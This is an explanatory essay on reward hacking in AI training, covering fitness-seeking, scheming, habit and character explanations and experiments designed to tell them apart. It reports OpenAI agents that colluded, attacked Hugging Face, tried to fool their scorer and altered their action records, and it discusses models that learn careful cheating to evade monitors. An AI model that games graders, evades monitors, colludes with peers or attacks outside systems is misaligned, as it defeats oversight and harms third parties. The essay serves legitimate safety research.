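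| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The comparison most relevant to what training selects is between the first and last rows. A training environment that doesn't detect cheating scores the model as in the last row, and its updates reinforce whatever the model did to get that score. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats, which is a reason not to treat the cheating rate as a fixed trait.

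The obvious remedy is to detect cheating during training and give it no reward, but that changes what training selects in two ways. Suppose an honest attempt at some hard task succeeds 30% of the time, and a cheat works 90% of the time unless a monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 90% of crude cheats and 20% of careful ones, the average rewards are:

- 0.09 for crude cheating
- 0.30 for an honest attempt
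- 0.72 for careful cheating

A model that had only tried crude cheating would learn to be honest, but one that sometimes happened to cheat carefully would learn to do so more often. METR similarly worries that models may learn to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, and it could become *more* concerned if later models misbehaved much less.

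### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) analyses why they joined, based largely on the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

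Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that around 60% of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would grade them. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts was the main motive for only around 30%. Many agents had more than one motive, and in total 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records. These figures are rough, because AI agents did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail.

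The agents already had a general way to produce the right answers. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers reached by the wrong route, so they looked for ways to fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the answers would have passed. This makes the incident something of a natural experiment, because agents with a simple habit of submitting whatever answer they could get would have stopped much earlier. These agents instead acted on their mistaken beliefs about the scorer.

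The agents also showed great interest in altering the record of their actions but apparently had no interest in altering their written reasoning, which a scorer with full access could also have read. OpenAI tries to avoid training on that reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have learned from training not to worry about scorers seeing it, though they may instead have got the idea from what they had read about the test. If training is the explanation, the agents had learned in some detail what gets scored.

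Some of the written reasoning looks like search in the ordinary sense. One agent considered a risky way of tampering with the scoring, guessed that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20%, and dropped the idea. The agent compared options by their expected effects, against a criterion stated in words, but it did so in written reasoning and not inside the activations. Part of the criterion came from the task, since the agents had been asked for an answer. But the task required a particular method, and nobody had asked them to satisfy the scorer by any means available.

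Other findings fit less well with the idea that the agents cared only about their scores. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help only other agents, and several ended their runs early as a result. Of the 100 agents, 21 joined the attack partly to help peers or the group. The agents also often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them.

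How training had produced this behaviour was outside METR's remit.

### Why several motives fit

Mallen and Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model* (2025), restated in a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives a way to think about that missing part. It describes a trained system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", tendencies that determine its actions. The aim is to work out which patterns would produce actions during training that cause training to keep those patterns. Unlike the counting argument, which is based on how many objectives would fit the training data, this approach considers the consequences of acting on each objective.

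Suppose a model learns to program in an environment where it can get full marks by writing in the expected outputs of the tests. According to the post, at least three sorts of pattern would do so:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something close to that, such as reward.
- A *schemer*, as described earlier, wants to be selected for the sake of some other, long-term aim.
- A *kludge* is a set of separate aims that happened to work in training, such as writing in the test outputs and telling users what they like to hear.

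All three get the maximum reward, so training has no basis for selecting one over another. In deployment, the fitness-seeker would look for new ways to score, the schemer might try to disable oversight, and the kludge would probably keep doing the same few things whether or not they still made sense. The post criticises how often people see a model hack its reward without asking which of the three is responsible.

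The evidence from recent models suggests three explanations for their behaviour, which differ slightly from the post's. The models may seek the score, they may have habits that scored well, which corresponds to a kludge, or they may play a character that cheats, which the post doesn't list separately. Scheming is a fourth possibility and the hardest to test for.

**Seeking the score.** Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such a model might want high reward in the current episode, reinforcement for each action, or deployment regardless of its reward. Redwood's longer essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, predicts that these models will be noticeable, because a model that cares only about the current task gains nothing by waiting for a better opportunity. It also predicts that they will be selfish enough that one copy would report another for a reward, and that they will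 respond quickly to new information about what is rewarded, perhaps without further training.

There is a theoretical objection to expecting training to produce a desire for reward. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a search can compress a complicated policy, but a desire for reward may compress it little or not at all, because a model that wants a high score still has to learn how to write programs, prove theorems and find loopholes. The desire helps most when the model keeps meeting graders that it hasn't seen before.

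**Habits that scored well.** This explanation fits most naturally with the argument that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. A model that has often scored well by inspecting test files will keep inspecting them. Its habits should be strongest in situations that resemble training and should continue for a while after they stop being rewarded. Such a model shouldn't be good at finding elaborate new strategies, so the July incident is hard to explain this way. A very general habit of working out what the grader checks could account for it, but the more general such a habit is, the less it differs from seeking the score.

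**A character that cheats.** Language models first learn to predict text by all kinds of people, so cheating in training might make a model behave more like the kind of person who cheats. Suppose that a model starts out 99% inclined to act as an honest character, who would cheat 1% of the time, and 1% inclined to act as a rogue, who would cheat half the time. If reinforcing a single cheat works like evidence about which character the model is, the rogue's share rises to

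(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

The rogue also lies and breaks other rules, so misbehaviour spreads to situations where nobody was training it. If the prompt says that cheating is fine, the honest character might cheat half the time too. Another instance of cheating is then not evidence of which character is acting, and the rogue's share stays at 1%. This accounts for both the spread of misbehaviour and the effect of inoculation prompts.

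*Shallow Beliefs* reports an experiment that counts against the simplest version of the idea that an honest character who thinks cheating is fine can cheat and stay honest. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents to instil the belief that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. Judging by the model's statements, the training succeeded. The model expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, even under adversarial questioning and in debate, and it described its own hacks more favourably. On the simplest version of the idea, this belief should have worked as well as the prompt, but according to the paper's subtitle, it "does not inoculate against emergent misalignment".

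The toy model with *a* and *b* explains that failure better. An inoculation prompt is present in training and absent afterwards, so the cheating can become tied to it. A belief stored in the weights is still there after training, so tying the cheating to it wouldn't make the cheating go away. This doesn't fully restore the habit explanation, because it doesn't account for the spread to unrelated misbehaviour. It is also possible that the documents changed what the model says about cheating without changing the character it plays.

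### Tests that could separate the explanations

On tasks like those in training, all of these models may behave identically, so a useful test has to change something that affects only one of them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs about the grader, so that its supposed preference conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models sided with each. The change should have little effect on a model whose goal is simply to help its users, while a model that seeks the score should follow the grader.

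The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models' choices increasingly favoured the grader during reinforcement learning. They also trained an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33% before this training to 86% after it. So the training taught the model more than a few fixed tricks, which wouldn't change when the model read something new about the grader.

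That is the best evidence so far for score-seeking, but the 86% comes from a model that researchers deliberately trained to hack, and it may not carry over to models that pick up hacking by accident. The implanted beliefs clearly affected behaviour in this experiment, but implanted beliefs may not all work the same way. In the failed inoculation by documents, a model professed a belief in every test, yet that belief did not affect how hacking generalised.

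Other tests would help, and the explanations make different predictions about them:

| Change | Seeks the score | Has habits that scored well | Plays a character that cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader wants something new | Switches to it | Changes little without more training | Depends on whether the character cares about graders |
| A loophole appears that is unlike any in training | Looks for it and uses it | Usually misses it | Uses it if it notices |
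| The model becomes convinced that nobody is scoring | Has no reason to cheat | Still cheats in familiar situations | Still cheats, and misbehaves in other ways |
| Reporting another copy's cheating earns a reward | Reports it | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The July agents did well on something like the loophole test, which is evidence for score-seeking, though their sacrifices for one another are evidence against purely selfish score-seeking. The misalignment that spreads from reward hacking is evidence for character, because it appears in tests that have little to do with the original score. Real models may well be mixtures, and Redwood Research expects much of the risk to come from models that only partly seek fitness.

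In their messages, the agents pressed each other to make sacrifices "for the collective", so some of their generosity may have come from the group rather than from training. The post on the behavioural selection model names this as a weakness of the model, which leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motives. The post's author also expects motives to evolve during deployment, particularly as AIs get better at remembering things and communicating with each other. So it could easily be wrong to infer what training had selected from the agents' behaviour on their fourth day together.

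Scheming is harder to test for, because a schemer also has reason to please the grader while doing so helps it get deployed. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, Anders compares models that want reward only in the current episode with models that also care about reward beyond it. Anders thinks the first kind is more likely, because reinforcement learning favours it. But the second kind might survive if the pressure against it is weak, or if it protects its goals by behaving as training demands. Developers could also accidentally select for the second kind by discarding the models whose misbehaviour they notice.

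Researchers could try to distinguish a model that wants only the current reward from a far-sighted one by offering it a choice between a higher score now and more influence later. The first kind should choose the score. The far-sighted kind might choose the influence, but if it suspected a test, it would choose the score too.
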